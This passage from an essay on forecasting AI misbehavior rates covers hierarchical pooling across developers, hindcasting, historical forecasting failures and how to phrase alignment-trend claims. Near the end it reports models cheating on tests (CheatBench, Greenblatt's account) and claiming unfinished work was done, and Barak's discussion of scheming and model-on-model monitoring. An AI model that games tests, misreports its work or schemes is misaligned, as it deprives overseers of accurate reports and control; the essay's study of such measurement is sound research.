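Fitting one line to all developers' models ignores those differences, while fitting a separate line to each developer ignores what the developers have in common. A hierarchical model is a compromise that estimates a trend for each developer partly from the other developers' data.

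It starts with an ordinary line for each developer:

log rate = developer's level + developer's slope × generation + error

The model then assumes that the slopes come from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its average and spread. Suppose developer A, whose models make up the invented series (16%, 9%, 5% and 2%), has four competitors with four models each. The second column shows the five fitted slopes.

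| Developer | Slope from its own four models | Slope after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.68 | −0.55 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| C | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| D | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| E | −0.32 | −0.31 |

The average slope is −0.28, and the variance of the five slopes is 0.102. Some of that variance comes from estimation error. Suppose the models typically fall 0.40 above or below their own developer's line on the log scale. Each slope then has a standard error of 0.40/√5, or 0.18, which accounts for 0.032 of the variance. The remaining 0.070 is the estimated variance of the true slopes.

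Partial pooling moves each developer's slope toward the average:

pooled slope = average + w × (own slope − average)

w = V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true slopes and E is the squared standard error of a developer's own slope. In the example, w is 0.070/0.102, or 0.69, so each slope keeps 69% of its distance from the average. A developer with many models has a small E, so its slope keeps nearly all of that distance. If the developers' true slopes were almost the same, V would be close to zero and every developer's estimate would be close to the average slope.

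The forecast for A's next models combines the pooled slope with A's own level. At generation 8, the three treatments of the slope give:

| Slope used for A | Forecast for generation 8 |
|---|---|
| A's own, −0.68 | 0.14% |
| Partially pooled, −0.55 | 0.29% |
| One slope for all developers, −0.28 | 1.3% |

The 95% interval around 0.29% runs from roughly 0.03% to 2.5%, which is wider than the interval from A's four models alone (0.03% to 0.66%). A's models missed their line by only 0.13, but the five developers together missed theirs by 0.40, which suggests that A's close fit was partly luck. If A's scatter is really 0.40, a forecast from its own line could be off by a factor of 11 either way, and partial pooling reduces this to about 8.5. Pooling the scatter also raises the degrees of freedom from 2 to 10, so the t multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.23. This all assumes that every developer has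 the same scatter, and if A's releases really are steadier than its competitors', the narrower interval was right.

The analyst also must assume the developers are exchangeable, meaning nothing known in advance suggests whose slope should be steeper. If A spends much more on safety than D, moving their slopes toward each other is hard to justify. The analyst can add spending to the model as a predictor, but five developers provide very little data for estimating its effect.

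For a sixth developer with no models yet, the forecast is the average slope. The 95% interval for that developer's slope runs from −1.11, where the misbehavior rate falls by two-thirds each generation, to +0.55, where it rises by nearly three-quarters.

Even the average slope is uncertain, and more models from the same companies do little about it. With J developers, its variance is

variance of the average slope = (V + E) / J

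More models per developer shrink E but leave V alone. Only more developers reduce both parts.

| Developers | Models from each | 95% interval for the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −0.68 to +0.12 |
| 5 | 100 | −0.61 to +0.05 |
| 20 | 4 | −0.43 to −0.13 |

Eighty models from 20 developers can establish that misbehavior is falling on average, which even 500 models from five developers can't do. But too few companies build frontier models to provide 20 comparable series. Having few model families causes the same problem. Manek's slopes for three families average −0.053 per doubling of size, and the 95% interval for a fourth family's slope runs from −0.33 to +0.22. The measure itself only ranges from 0.5 to 1, so this interval is too wide to be informative.

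The spread of the slopes is even harder to estimate than their average. In the invented example, the standard deviation of the five fitted slopes is 0.32, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.92. Statisticians often fit these models with Bayesian methods, which need a prior for the spread. With five developers, that prior strongly affects how far the slopes move, so an analyst should report the results under more than one prior.

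In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published HiBayES, a framework and software for fitting such models. It is designed for evaluations with nested data, such as repeated runs of a task within a domain, and for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. An analyst could put developers at the top of the hierarchy and generations below them. The software would handle counts, zeros and uneven numbers of runs more reliably than the hand calculation above, but the analyst would still have only one slope per developer to learn from.

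Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had already combined families in this way to forecast capabilities in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They used about 100 public models instead of training their own size suite, and summarized each model's benchmark scores in a few underlying capability measures. Families could differ in how efficiently they turned training compute into capability, but the researchers assumed that capability had the same relationship to performance on harder tasks in every family. They could then predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks.

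That assumption is reasonable for capabilities, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. It is much less safe for misbehavior, which correlates only weakly with capability in most recent studies. On CheatBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Opus 5. Newer models are generally more capable in both families, so a curve relating capability to cheating would need to slope upward for Google and downward for Anthropic.

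### Six lineages in the One-Word Census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tests a trend across generations on several long series at once, which is rare. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, each asking them to name something, such as a tree, a tool or a flower, in one word. He normally gave each model every prompt eight times. He measured how conventional the answers were, which has no direct connection to misbehavior, but the statistical problem is the same.

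The score is the average of −log₂(p), where p is how common an answer is among the other models. A lower score means more conventional answers, and each additional bit means answers that are half as common on average. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Six lineages (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek) had at least five releases each, for 58 models in total. Parikh subtracted each lineage's average score so that a lineage with generally conventional answers couldn't create a trend by having newer models. The rank correlation between release order and the adjusted scores was −0.27, so answers tended to become more conventional.

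To test whether chance could explain this, he shuffled the models' scores within each lineage 20,000 times, recalculating the correlation each time, and got a p-value of 0.042. Pooling helps here because a single series of four models can't produce a p-value below 0.083 on the exact rank test. Six such series would have 24⁶ combined orders, about 190 million, so even a modest tendency shared by several lineages could show up.

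The test still assumes that, without a trend, every order within a lineage is equally likely, so the p-value of 0.042 is too low if models inherit from one another. Its result also applies only to these six lineages. Parikh counts a decline in four of them, and six coin tosses give at least four heads 34% of the time. That count ignores how steep the declines are, but it shows that six lineages can establish little about a seventh.

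The Claude lineage strongly affects the result. Its scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to between 1.00 and 1.21 for several of the Opus 4 models. Fable 5 then scored 1.76, Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, although some other recent Claude models stayed low. Ending Claude's series just before Fable 5 strengthens the correlation across the six lineages to −0.43 (p = 0.001). Parikh chose that cutoff after seeing the scores and calls it exploratory. Because it removes the models that broke the trend, the resulting p-value isn't evidence for the trend. The reversal is more useful to a forecaster, because it followed nine Claude releases over which scores had mostly fallen.

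Release order mixes small, cheap models with flagships. Google's series, for example, runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.6 Flash. When Parikh compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, most of the effect disappeared, leaving a correlation of −0.12 (p = 0.42). He concludes that there is no trend across the whole panel.

Controlling for tier is a rough substitute for controlling for size, since developers don't disclose the size of most of these models. Parikh acknowledges that his collection doesn't separate size from generation, or either of them from the intensity of post-training. Post-training can have a large effect. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model but scored 1.61 and 3.23, a larger difference than between the first and last releases of any lineage that declined.

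Settings also affect scores. Twenty-five models that let users turn reasoning off averaged 1.54 with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning. If developers made reasoning the default partway through a lineage, answers would seem to become more conventional even if nothing else about the models changed.

The census also gives reason to doubt that developers are independent. When models from more than 20 labs were asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak," and when they were asked for a tool, 95% were "hammer." The developers may have trained on much of the same text or used similar methods. If their models are also alike in how they misbehave, the developers' slopes will tend to be correlated, and five developers will provide less information about the next model than five independent ones would.

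## Testing the method on forecasts whose outcome is known

Pooling developers' models makes an estimate steadier, but it doesn't show whether extending a trend forecasts well. An analyst can check that with a hindcast, by hiding the latest points in a series, forecasting them from the earlier ones, and comparing the forecasts with the hidden values.

### A hindcast on four models

The analyst picks a cutoff, fits the curve only to points before it, and forecasts every point after it. The analyst records how many steps ahead each forecast was and how far off it was, then moves the cutoff and repeats. Averaging the errors for each number of steps ahead shows how quickly forecasts get worse as they extend further.

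The analyst compares the curve's errors with those of a naive rule. The simplest is "no change," which forecasts that every later model will score the same as the last one before the cutoff. If the curve's errors aren't smaller than this rule's, the curve isn't worth using.

The table runs every possible hindcast on the invented rates of 16%, 9%, 5% and 2%, using a straight line on log rates.

| Generations fitted | Generation forecast | Line on log rates | No change | Actual rate |
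|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 5.1% | 9% | 5% |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 2.8% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 2.8% | 5% | 2% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 2.8% | 5% | 2% |

The line is more accurate in all four forecasts, but three of them are for generation 4, so any chance variation in that model's score affects all three. Only the last row also tests a prediction interval, because the other rows fit a line to two points, which leaves no residuals for estimating scatter. The first three rates happen to lie almost exactly on a line, so even with a t multiplier of 12.7 the 95% interval runs only from 2.5% to 3.2%, and generation 4's rate of 2% falls outside it. This single miss doesn't show whether the method is bad, since a good method's 95% interval also misses about one time in 20.

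Testing a forecast that fits four models and looks four generations ahead takes eight models. Farmer and Lafond give a formula for the number of hindcasts in a series of T points when each fit uses m + 1 of them:

number of hindcasts = (T − m − 1) × (T − m) / 2

With six points per fit, as in most of their tests, a series of 20 points allows 105 hindcasts, a series of ten allows ten, and a series of four allows none.

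A few hindcasts can also mislead because the result depends on the cutoff date. *State-level tracking of COVID-19 in the United States* compares an epidemic model's three-week forecasts of deaths with a log-linear trend fitted to the previous 31 days. The model did worse than the trend in forecasts from May 1, 2020, better in those from May 15, and about the same in those from June 1.

Analysts can spoil a hindcast by choosing the curve after looking at the held-out points. With four public scores this is nearly unavoidable, since anyone fitting the series has already seen generation 4. Fields with longer records offer forecasts made in advance whose outcomes are now known.

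### Two epidemics and a bell curve

Farr's law, which dates from 1840, holds that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical bell curve. In 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied it to AIDS in the United States. They had six annual counts, which rose from 920 cases in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, and a bell curve fitted them closely.

| Year | Cases | Ratio to previous year |
|---|---|---|
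| 1987 | 19,333 (reported) | |
| 1988 | 21,978 (forecast) | 1.137 |
| 1989 | 21,604 (forecast) | 0.983 |
| 1990 | 18,363 (forecast) | 0.850 |

In the last column, each ratio is about 0.865 times the one before, so the curve's growth slows and then turns into decline at a date fixed by the rate of slowing. A bell curve is a quadratic on a log scale, the same shape that gave 0.012% for generation 8 of the invented series.

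Bregman and Langmuir expected the AIDS epidemic to peak in late 1988, fall to a low level by the mid-1990s, and total about 200,000 cases. More than 40,000 cases were reported in 1990 alone, over twice their forecast for that year. The total passed 200,000 by the end of 1991 and 500,000 in 1995. A broader official definition of AIDS added many cases from 1993 onward, but that can't explain the error in the 1990 forecast.

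The error came from inferring the decline from the shape of the rise. People usually develop AIDS years after infection, so the cases of the 1990s depended largely on how many people already had the virus, which annual case counts don't show. The main alternative at the time started from estimates of infections. It multiplied the number of people infected in each past year by the share expected to fall ill in the forecast year, then added up the results. According to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, the official projections made this way started too high and came down toward the reported numbers as estimates of infection and incubation improved. A model of the process can also be wrong, but researchers could correct this one by measuring its inputs better.

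The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center in Seattle, used a similar bell curve for COVID-19 thirty years later. In late March 2020, its first US forecast was about 81,000 deaths over four months, with an interval from about 38,000 to 162,000. It also forecast fewer than ten deaths a day by early June. The actual total was nearly 150,000, which is inside the interval, but hundreds of people were still dying every day in early June. In early April, IHME lowered its forecast to about 60,000 deaths by August, and the country passed that number before May.

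COVID-19 deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen, because social distancing slowed the spread without stopping it. They had been expected to fall about as quickly as they rose. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* dates IHME's pure curve fitting from March 25 to April 29. On May 4, IHME switched to a hybrid that added an epidemiological model, which tracks how many people are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered.

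The published version of that comparison shows how hard it is to build a track record even when outcomes arrive daily. The researchers reviewed 386 forecasting models and could evaluate only seven. Among other things, they required a downloadable archive of dated forecasts, because overwritten forecasts can't be scored. They also note that IHME's model changed with nearly every release, so the errors of one release may not indicate how accurate the next will be.

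Forecast intervals also performed poorly. In *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data*, averaging several forecasts generally helped, and the combined forecasts had good intervals in May and June 2020. But from August to December, most models had trouble producing reliable intervals.

### Hubbert's oil peak

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, forecast US oil production partly from a geological estimate of the total amount that would ever be produced, which the production data didn't contain. On a chart of annual output, that total is the area under the curve, so the curve has to rise, peak and fall in a way that encloses the estimated area.

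Hubbert estimated that the US would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total, based on another geologist's survey of oil-bearing basins and allowances for offshore fields and better recovery. The country had already produced 52.5 billion, which left 97.5 billion, or 40 years of production at the 1955 rate of 2.42 billion barrels a year. Since output was still rising and would have to decline gradually, the peak couldn't be far off, and he put it at about 1965. He also drew a curve for a total of 200 billion barrels. According to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, he got that figure by arbitrarily adding 50 billion. Raising the total by a third delayed the peak only to about 1970.

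Production did peak in 1970, at just over 9.6 million barrels a day according to Tomain's *Twin Peaks* (2019). Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* compares the peak with the higher of Hubbert's two curves, which gave 3 billion barrels for the year. The actual figure was 3.5 billion, which is a very good result for a forecast made 14 years ahead.

Hubbert's forecast held up for decades before failing badly. Companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock, and annual US crude output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. MarineLink had earlier reported that combined output of oil, gas and condensates was on course to pass its 1972 record. Hubbert's total counted oil that producers could recover with the methods of his day. He considered better recovery from existing fields, but expected it mainly to make the decline more gradual.

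His own paper includes a smaller example of what went wrong. Illinois had an oil boom after 1905, when prospectors relied on rocks visible at the surface. They found most of what that method could find in about five years, and output declined for the next 25. In 1937, companies began exploring with the seismograph, and by 1940 the state had reached a second peak, considerably higher than the first. A curve fitted to Illinois production in 1930 would have matched the data well and predicted further decline. A new training recipe could make a forecast from an alignment trend fail in the same way.

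Hubbert's world forecast did much worse than his US one. He expected a peak around 2000, but Science News' *The Oracle of Oil* reports that production surpassed his forecast and exceeded 30 billion barrels in 2014. The quality of the estimated total probably explains much of the difference. Geologists had explored the United States thoroughly, but for the Middle East Hubbert had to raise an estimate only a few years old from 155 billion to 375 billion barrels, and he called the new figure a rough order of magnitude.

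### A ceiling for the US population

In 1920, the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the 13 US censuses from 1790 to 1910. They assumed that growth is proportional both to the existing population and to the room left for more people. In its final form, the curve was

population in millions = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.03133 × years since 1780))

The ceiling is 197 million. The inflection point, at half the ceiling, falls in 1914, four years after the last census they used.

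Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, checked the forecasts against three new censuses. The curve was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. Later counts, collected in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, allow a much longer test. The last two columns below show forecasts from naive rules that repeat the growth from 1900 to 1910, first as a number of people and then as a percentage. All figures are in millions, with errors in brackets.

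| Year | Counted | Logistic curve | Same number added each decade | Same percentage added each decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 (+2%) | 107.9 (+2%) | 111.3 (+5%) |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 (+4%) | 139.9 (+6%) | 163.0 (+24%) |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 (−17%) | 187.8 (−8%) | 289.0 (+42%) |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 (−34%) | 235.8 (−16%) | 512.3 (+82%) |

For thirty years the logistic curve was the best of the three. By 1970 the population had passed its supposed ceiling, and a straight line that needs only two censuses was doing better. (The counts for 1970 and 2000 include Alaska and Hawaii, but in 1970 those states had only about a million people.)

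Refitting the curve to more data made its forecast for 1950 worse. After the original curve overestimated the 1940 population, Pearl and colleagues refitted it to all 16 censuses, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The new curve gave 143.8 million for 1950 and the old one gave 148.7 million, while the census counted 151.3 million. Birth rates had been unusually low during the Depression, and the refitted curve represented the slowdown as the approach to a limit, just before the postwar baby boom.

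Pearl and Reed had always said that their curve would hold only without a "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of the circumstances of growth. In 1940 they said they didn't know whether such a change had happened and would have to wait for the next census. The condition therefore gives little protection to someone using the forecast, who learns that the condition has failed only when the forecast fails. Pearl and Reed also acknowledged in their 1920 paper, which Shulman (1997) quotes at length in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, that fitting a curve can't by itself demonstrate the law behind a change.

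In a famous counterexample, the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who invented the logistic curve, used early US censuses in 1840 to forecast the population in 1940 and was off by less than 1%, according to the Mathematical Association of America. This looks like luck, because data that show growth at a constant percentage rate contain almost no information about a ceiling. In an 1845 memoir, which Shulman translates, Verhulst presented the US counts from 1790 to 1840 as an example of such growth, with no visible effect of limited resources.

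### Why early data barely limit the ceiling

The reason lies in the equation for logistic growth. If y is the current level, L is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate, then

current growth rate = r × (1 − y/L)

An analyst can learn about the ceiling only from how much growth has already slowed, and that slowdown equals the share of the ceiling reached so far.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Slowdown in the growth rate | Slowdown if the ceiling were twice as high |
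|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

At 2% of the ceiling, testing whether the ceiling is really twice as high means telling a growth rate of, say, 29.4% from one of 29.7%, a difference that noise in the data easily hides. At 50% of the ceiling, the two rates would be 15% and 22.5%.

For example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 can pass through the four points 1.0, 2.0, 3.9 and 7.5. An exponential curve, which has no ceiling, comes within 1% of all four. By the eighth point, the S-curve has reached 56 and the exponential 110. By the twelfth, they are at 95 and about 1,600.

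Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured this uncertainty by simulation in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They generated data from known S-curves, added noise, fitted new curves about 35,000 times, and compared the fitted ceilings with the true ones. They found that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis gives almost the same rule of thumb, but with 95% confidence.

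These conditions are favorable, because the simulated data came from an S-curve and, halfway up, the growth rate has already fallen by half. Pearl and Reed's data met the requirements fairly well, since the 1910 population was 47% of their ceiling and census counts are accurate to a few percent. Yet by 1990 the United States had more than 237 million people, the figure 20% above their ceiling. The simulations allow for noise but not for a change in the process. A logistic that Texas A&M University fitted to the censuses up to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million.

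Modis adds that fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He correctly points out that this was within the expected error, but an error range that wide also limits how useful the forecast was.

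That bias may partly explain why the turning points in these cases fall soon after the last data point or before it. Bregman and Langmuir's peak came one year after their last data point, and Pearl and Reed's inflection came four years after theirs. The sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026 had its inflection inside the data. When growth has slowed a little by chance, a curve that can bend tends to bend where the slowdown occurred.

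A falling misbehavior rate has the same problem upside down, with an unknown floor instead of an unknown ceiling.

### Forecasts that kept expecting a bend

Forecasts that don't come from fitted curves can also flatten too soon. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projects how much solar power the world will install. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a chart by the researcher A.E. Hoekstra that compares many editions of these projections with what was actually installed. Each edition started from a record year and projected that installations would level off or even fall slightly, but each time they kept growing.

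However, the agency's forecasts were scenarios based on assumptions about government policy, not curves fitted to past installations. That probably accounts for much of the error, because policy support grew while solar modules kept getting cheaper, by about 10% a year since 1980 in Farmer and Lafond's data. One low edition could have been bad luck, but a long run of errors in the same direction reveals a bias, so a hindcast should record the direction of each miss as well as its size. Alexander finds the same pattern in United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly forecast that steep declines would ease.

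Alexander uses these cases against people who dismiss a forecast of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He accepts that they do, but this is equally true of a trend that will bend next month and one that will bend in thirty years, so it can't show that AI will stop short of any particular level. Someone who wants to claim that can either model the process, with estimates of things like data center growth and algorithmic progress, and explain where existing models go wrong, or admit to treating the process as a black box. In the second case, Alexander thinks the default should be Lindy's law, which at least gives a rough date for the bend based on the trend's age.

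The argument is sound but limited, because its examples are all forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early. Forecasts that predicted one too late would also be easy to list. Extending the 1900–1910 percentage growth rate would have put the US population in 2000 at 512 million, a far larger error than Pearl and Reed's. Alexander's own essay includes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Engineers could have predicted that limit from what they knew about engines, but nobody could have inferred it from the earlier speeds.

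In arguments about alignment, neither "the improvement will level off" nor "the improvement will continue" is a forecast until someone names a generation and a rate.

### Fifty-three technologies

Single cases can't show how often extrapolation works, because people remember the spectacular ones. Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene, beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then ran every hindcast the data allowed, each time calculating the average rate of decline over the previous six years and extending it by up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecast errors.

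To compare volatile technologies with steady ones, they divided each error by the technology's own year-to-year scatter. The average squared error then grew with the forecast horizon about as their random-walk formula predicts. If yearly shocks are independent, a typical error is about 1.5 times the estimated yearly scatter for a forecast one year ahead, 4.5 times for five years, and 14 times for 20 years. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier study of technology forecasts that also found errors growing steadily with the horizon.

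The growth of forecast errors with distance matched the formula, but the squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks added up faster. Farmer and Lafond got a close match by adding this persistence to the model, using one value for all 53 technologies because no single series was long enough to estimate one separately.

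Four model generations are too few to detect such persistence, but its effect would be large. If squared errors for the invented series were also twice as large as the random walk predicts, the interval for generation 8 would widen from 0.01–1.6% to about 0.003–4.5%. The new upper limit is more than double the rate of the last model tested.

The technologies also suggest how much scatter to expect. Those that improved faster had larger yearly scatter, with an R-squared of 0.87 for the line

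scatter = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of decline

where both are on the log scale. The invented misbehavior rate falls by 0.69 per generation, which would go with a scatter of about 0.55. Its three steps gave an estimate of 0.19. A generation isn't a year and a misbehavior rate isn't a cost, so this is only a loose comparison, but it is another reason to suspect that four points lying close to a line got there partly by luck.

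Some of Farmer and Lafond's other results favor extrapolation. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, although at longer horizons progress tended to be slower than predicted. Using more past data reduced the errors, which were smallest with 16 yearly changes, the longest history they tested in detail. Technologies sometimes broke from their trends, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to ruin the method. Expert judgment won't necessarily do better. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

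Their selection of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They used each technology's full history to decide whether its cost had really fallen, but a forecaster partway through that history couldn't have seen the rest of it. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, corn and nuclear power, whose cost rose. Someone choosing an alignment trend to extrapolate makes a similar selection by starting from a behavior already known to have improved.

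Refitting a trend against a different horizontal axis is a weak check on a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. An analyst who gets matching forecasts from release dates and from a capability index therefore shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

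### What these records had

Farmer and Lafond's result came from series that ran from 8 to 79 years. The method's errors were still shrinking when the researchers reached 16 changes, and series on model misbehavior rarely have more than four or five comparable points.

Cost per unit is also a steadier measure than an audit score, because alignment tests change with almost every system card. It isn't perfect, since a television from 1970 is a different product from one made in 1950, and Farmer and Lafond believe that better measures would have improved their forecasts. Epidemic data are less stable. When Modis returned to his curve for US AIDS cases after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by as much as 80%.

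The third advantage was having many separate series. Detecting the persistence in the shocks took 53 of them. Hubbert had only one series, for US oil production, but he also had an independent estimate of the total recoverable oil, which set the area under his curve. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much misbehavior training can remove.

Developers could supply some of the missing data. If one of them reran a single test suite on its last eight flagship models, an analyst who fitted four models at a time could make ten hindcasts, though only one would look four generations ahead. Five developers doing this would provide 50 hindcasts, five of them at that distance. That would be far more than anyone has now, but five are too few to check a 95% interval four generations ahead, since a method that succeeds only 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time.

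The choice of suite would matter too, because one built from the failures of older models would steepen the trend and make the hindcasts look better than real forecasts would have been. Analysts can build the safest record by publishing dated forecasts before each release and leaving them unedited.

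## Wording a claim about an alignment trend, or judging one

Few statements about alignment trends are precise enough to score later. "Our models are becoming more aligned" could mean that one model did better on a test than an earlier one, that the developer's training caused the improvement, that the next release will be more aligned, or that there is less reason to worry about models nobody has built yet. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

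### Four claims and the evidence for each

The most modest claim is that some models scored lower than others on a particular test. The developer has to run all of them under the same conditions, often enough that chance can't explain the difference. If the invented rates of 16%, 9%, 5% and 2% came from 3,000 runs per model, the developer could write:

> "Generation 4 misbehaved in 2% of 3,000 runs on version 3 of our test (95% interval 1.6% to 2.6%). Generation 3 misbehaved in 5% (4.3% to 5.8%) when we reran it under the same conditions, with safeguards off."

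This leaves out the word "aligned" because the test covers only some of what people mean by it.

A developer who says its methods reduced the behavior is making a claim about cause. The best evidence is an experiment that trains the same model with and without the method, then tests both versions in situations unlike the training data:

> "Adding this dataset to otherwise identical training cut one model's misbehavior rate from 20% to 5% on tests that don't resemble the data, a fall of 15 points (95% interval 12 to 18, from 1,000 runs of each version). We have tried it at one model size."

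That interval covers only chance variation in testing. Two training runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models, so the developer should also repeat the training. The Sonnet 4 experiments support a claim of this kind about blackmail.

Predicting that the next model will probably score lower takes several comparable scores and an assumption about future training. If the log-linear trend holds, generation 5 has about a 95% chance of scoring below generation 4's 2%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate because it uses only the direction of each step. It assumes that, before any data, every possible value for the chance of a fall is equally likely. After s falls in n steps, the probability that the next step is also a fall is

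(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Three falls in three steps give 4/5, or 80%. The developer could write:

> "If we keep improving our training at about the same pace and the test stays the same, there is an 80% chance that our next flagship will score below 2%. Our central forecast is 1.1%, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.46% to 2.7% if the log-linear trend holds."

The 80% is lower than the interval alone would imply, which leaves some room for the trend to break.

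The strongest claim is that much more capable models will be aligned. Anyone making it should define "much more capable" and "aligned," explain why training will still work at that scale, and say how testers will recognize misbehavior in work they can't follow. Four scores help with none of this, and an honest sentence would make that clear:

> "Curves that fit our scores about equally well give misbehavior rates from 0.01% to 20% four generations ahead. We think a model that capable will be aligned (60% probability), mostly because of how we will train and check it and little because of the trend."

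A quick way to tell which claim someone is making is to ask what result would change their mind. Rerunning the test could refute a comparison of scores, and results from the next release could refute a forecast about it. If no result from the next few years would change their mind, their claim is about distant models, even if they cite many recent scores.

### Leike, Barak and Greenblatt

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike compares Claude models from May, September and November 2025 on one automated audit. Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and Opus 4.5 was better still. He adds that OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, with GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5. These results are good evidence that misalignment scores fell, and since Anthropic's training was targeted, he can reasonably argue that its methods helped.

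He goes further in concluding that alignment "increasingly looks solvable." He argues that developers only need to align a model about as good as people at alignment research, which could then work out how to align its successors. People could still check its work because the subject is their own field. He thinks current models are getting close to that level, so the trend in audit scores has to hold only a fairly short way beyond them, not all the way to superintelligence.

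Leike calls the audit "very imperfect" but the best metric available. He describes aligning models whose actions people can't understand as an unsolved problem. With such models, developers would be improving their score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust." His team also made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear way to check the answer.

The weakest part of the argument is the handover to the automated researcher. In a comment under the essay, a reader objects that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so they can't correct one another as independent research groups do. Leike suggests having models replicate important results many times, but replication mainly catches random errors. An audit of how a model treats users doesn't measure errors that all its copies share.

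In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, published in March, Barak agrees that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, but he thinks the improvement is too small given the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions, so there are no data points to refit.

What Barak adds to the observed trend is a second line, for how well behaved a model needs to be. Simple arithmetic shows why it matters:

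expected harm = misbehavior rate × number of tasks × harm per failure

The misbehavior rate in the invented example falls eightfold over three steps. If the number of tasks and the harm per failure each double with every generation, their product grows 64-fold, and expected harm rises eightfold. Barak could therefore be right even if every published score improves. But nobody has measured how fast the stakes are rising, so the size of the gap is a matter of judgment.

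Barak also finds hope in the lack of significant scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He warns that if models did start to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard. A falling misbehavior rate can't rule out scheming, because a scheming model might show the same decline.

In April, Ryan Greenblatt gave a much less favorable account of current models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, often without supervision. The models claimed to have finished incomplete work, played down problems, and quite often cheated on very hard tasks without making clear that they had. He found them much more misaligned than their system cards had led him to expect. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual way of using them and partly to Anthropic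 overfitting to its own metrics and experience, and suspects that commercial incentives may explain some of the rest.

Greenblatt also found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it was asked to do, so he and Leike don't disagree much about the direction of the trend. The larger difference is in the tasks, because Greenblatt pushes each model close to the limit of its abilities, and that limit moves with every release.

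Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model misbehaves in 30% of tasks near the limit of its ability and 1% of easier ones. On a fixed test, half the tasks are near the limit for one generation but only a tenth are for the next, so the measured rate falls from 15.5% to 3.9%. Someone who always gives the newest model the hardest work it can manage sees 30% both times. The same two models can therefore show a decline on a fixed test but not in demanding use, and anyone forecasting the behavior of much more capable models has to specify whether they mean a fixed set of tasks or tasks near each model's limit.

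For tasks as hard for the model as his own were, Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problems he saw will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will virtually disappear. He thinks similar misbehavior will very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. His forecasts include dates and probabilities, which is rare in this debate, but only someone who works with models as he does could score them.

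He also has the impression that models are improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful. This claim compares two slopes, and he has not measured either of them.

### Forecasting the next Astra model

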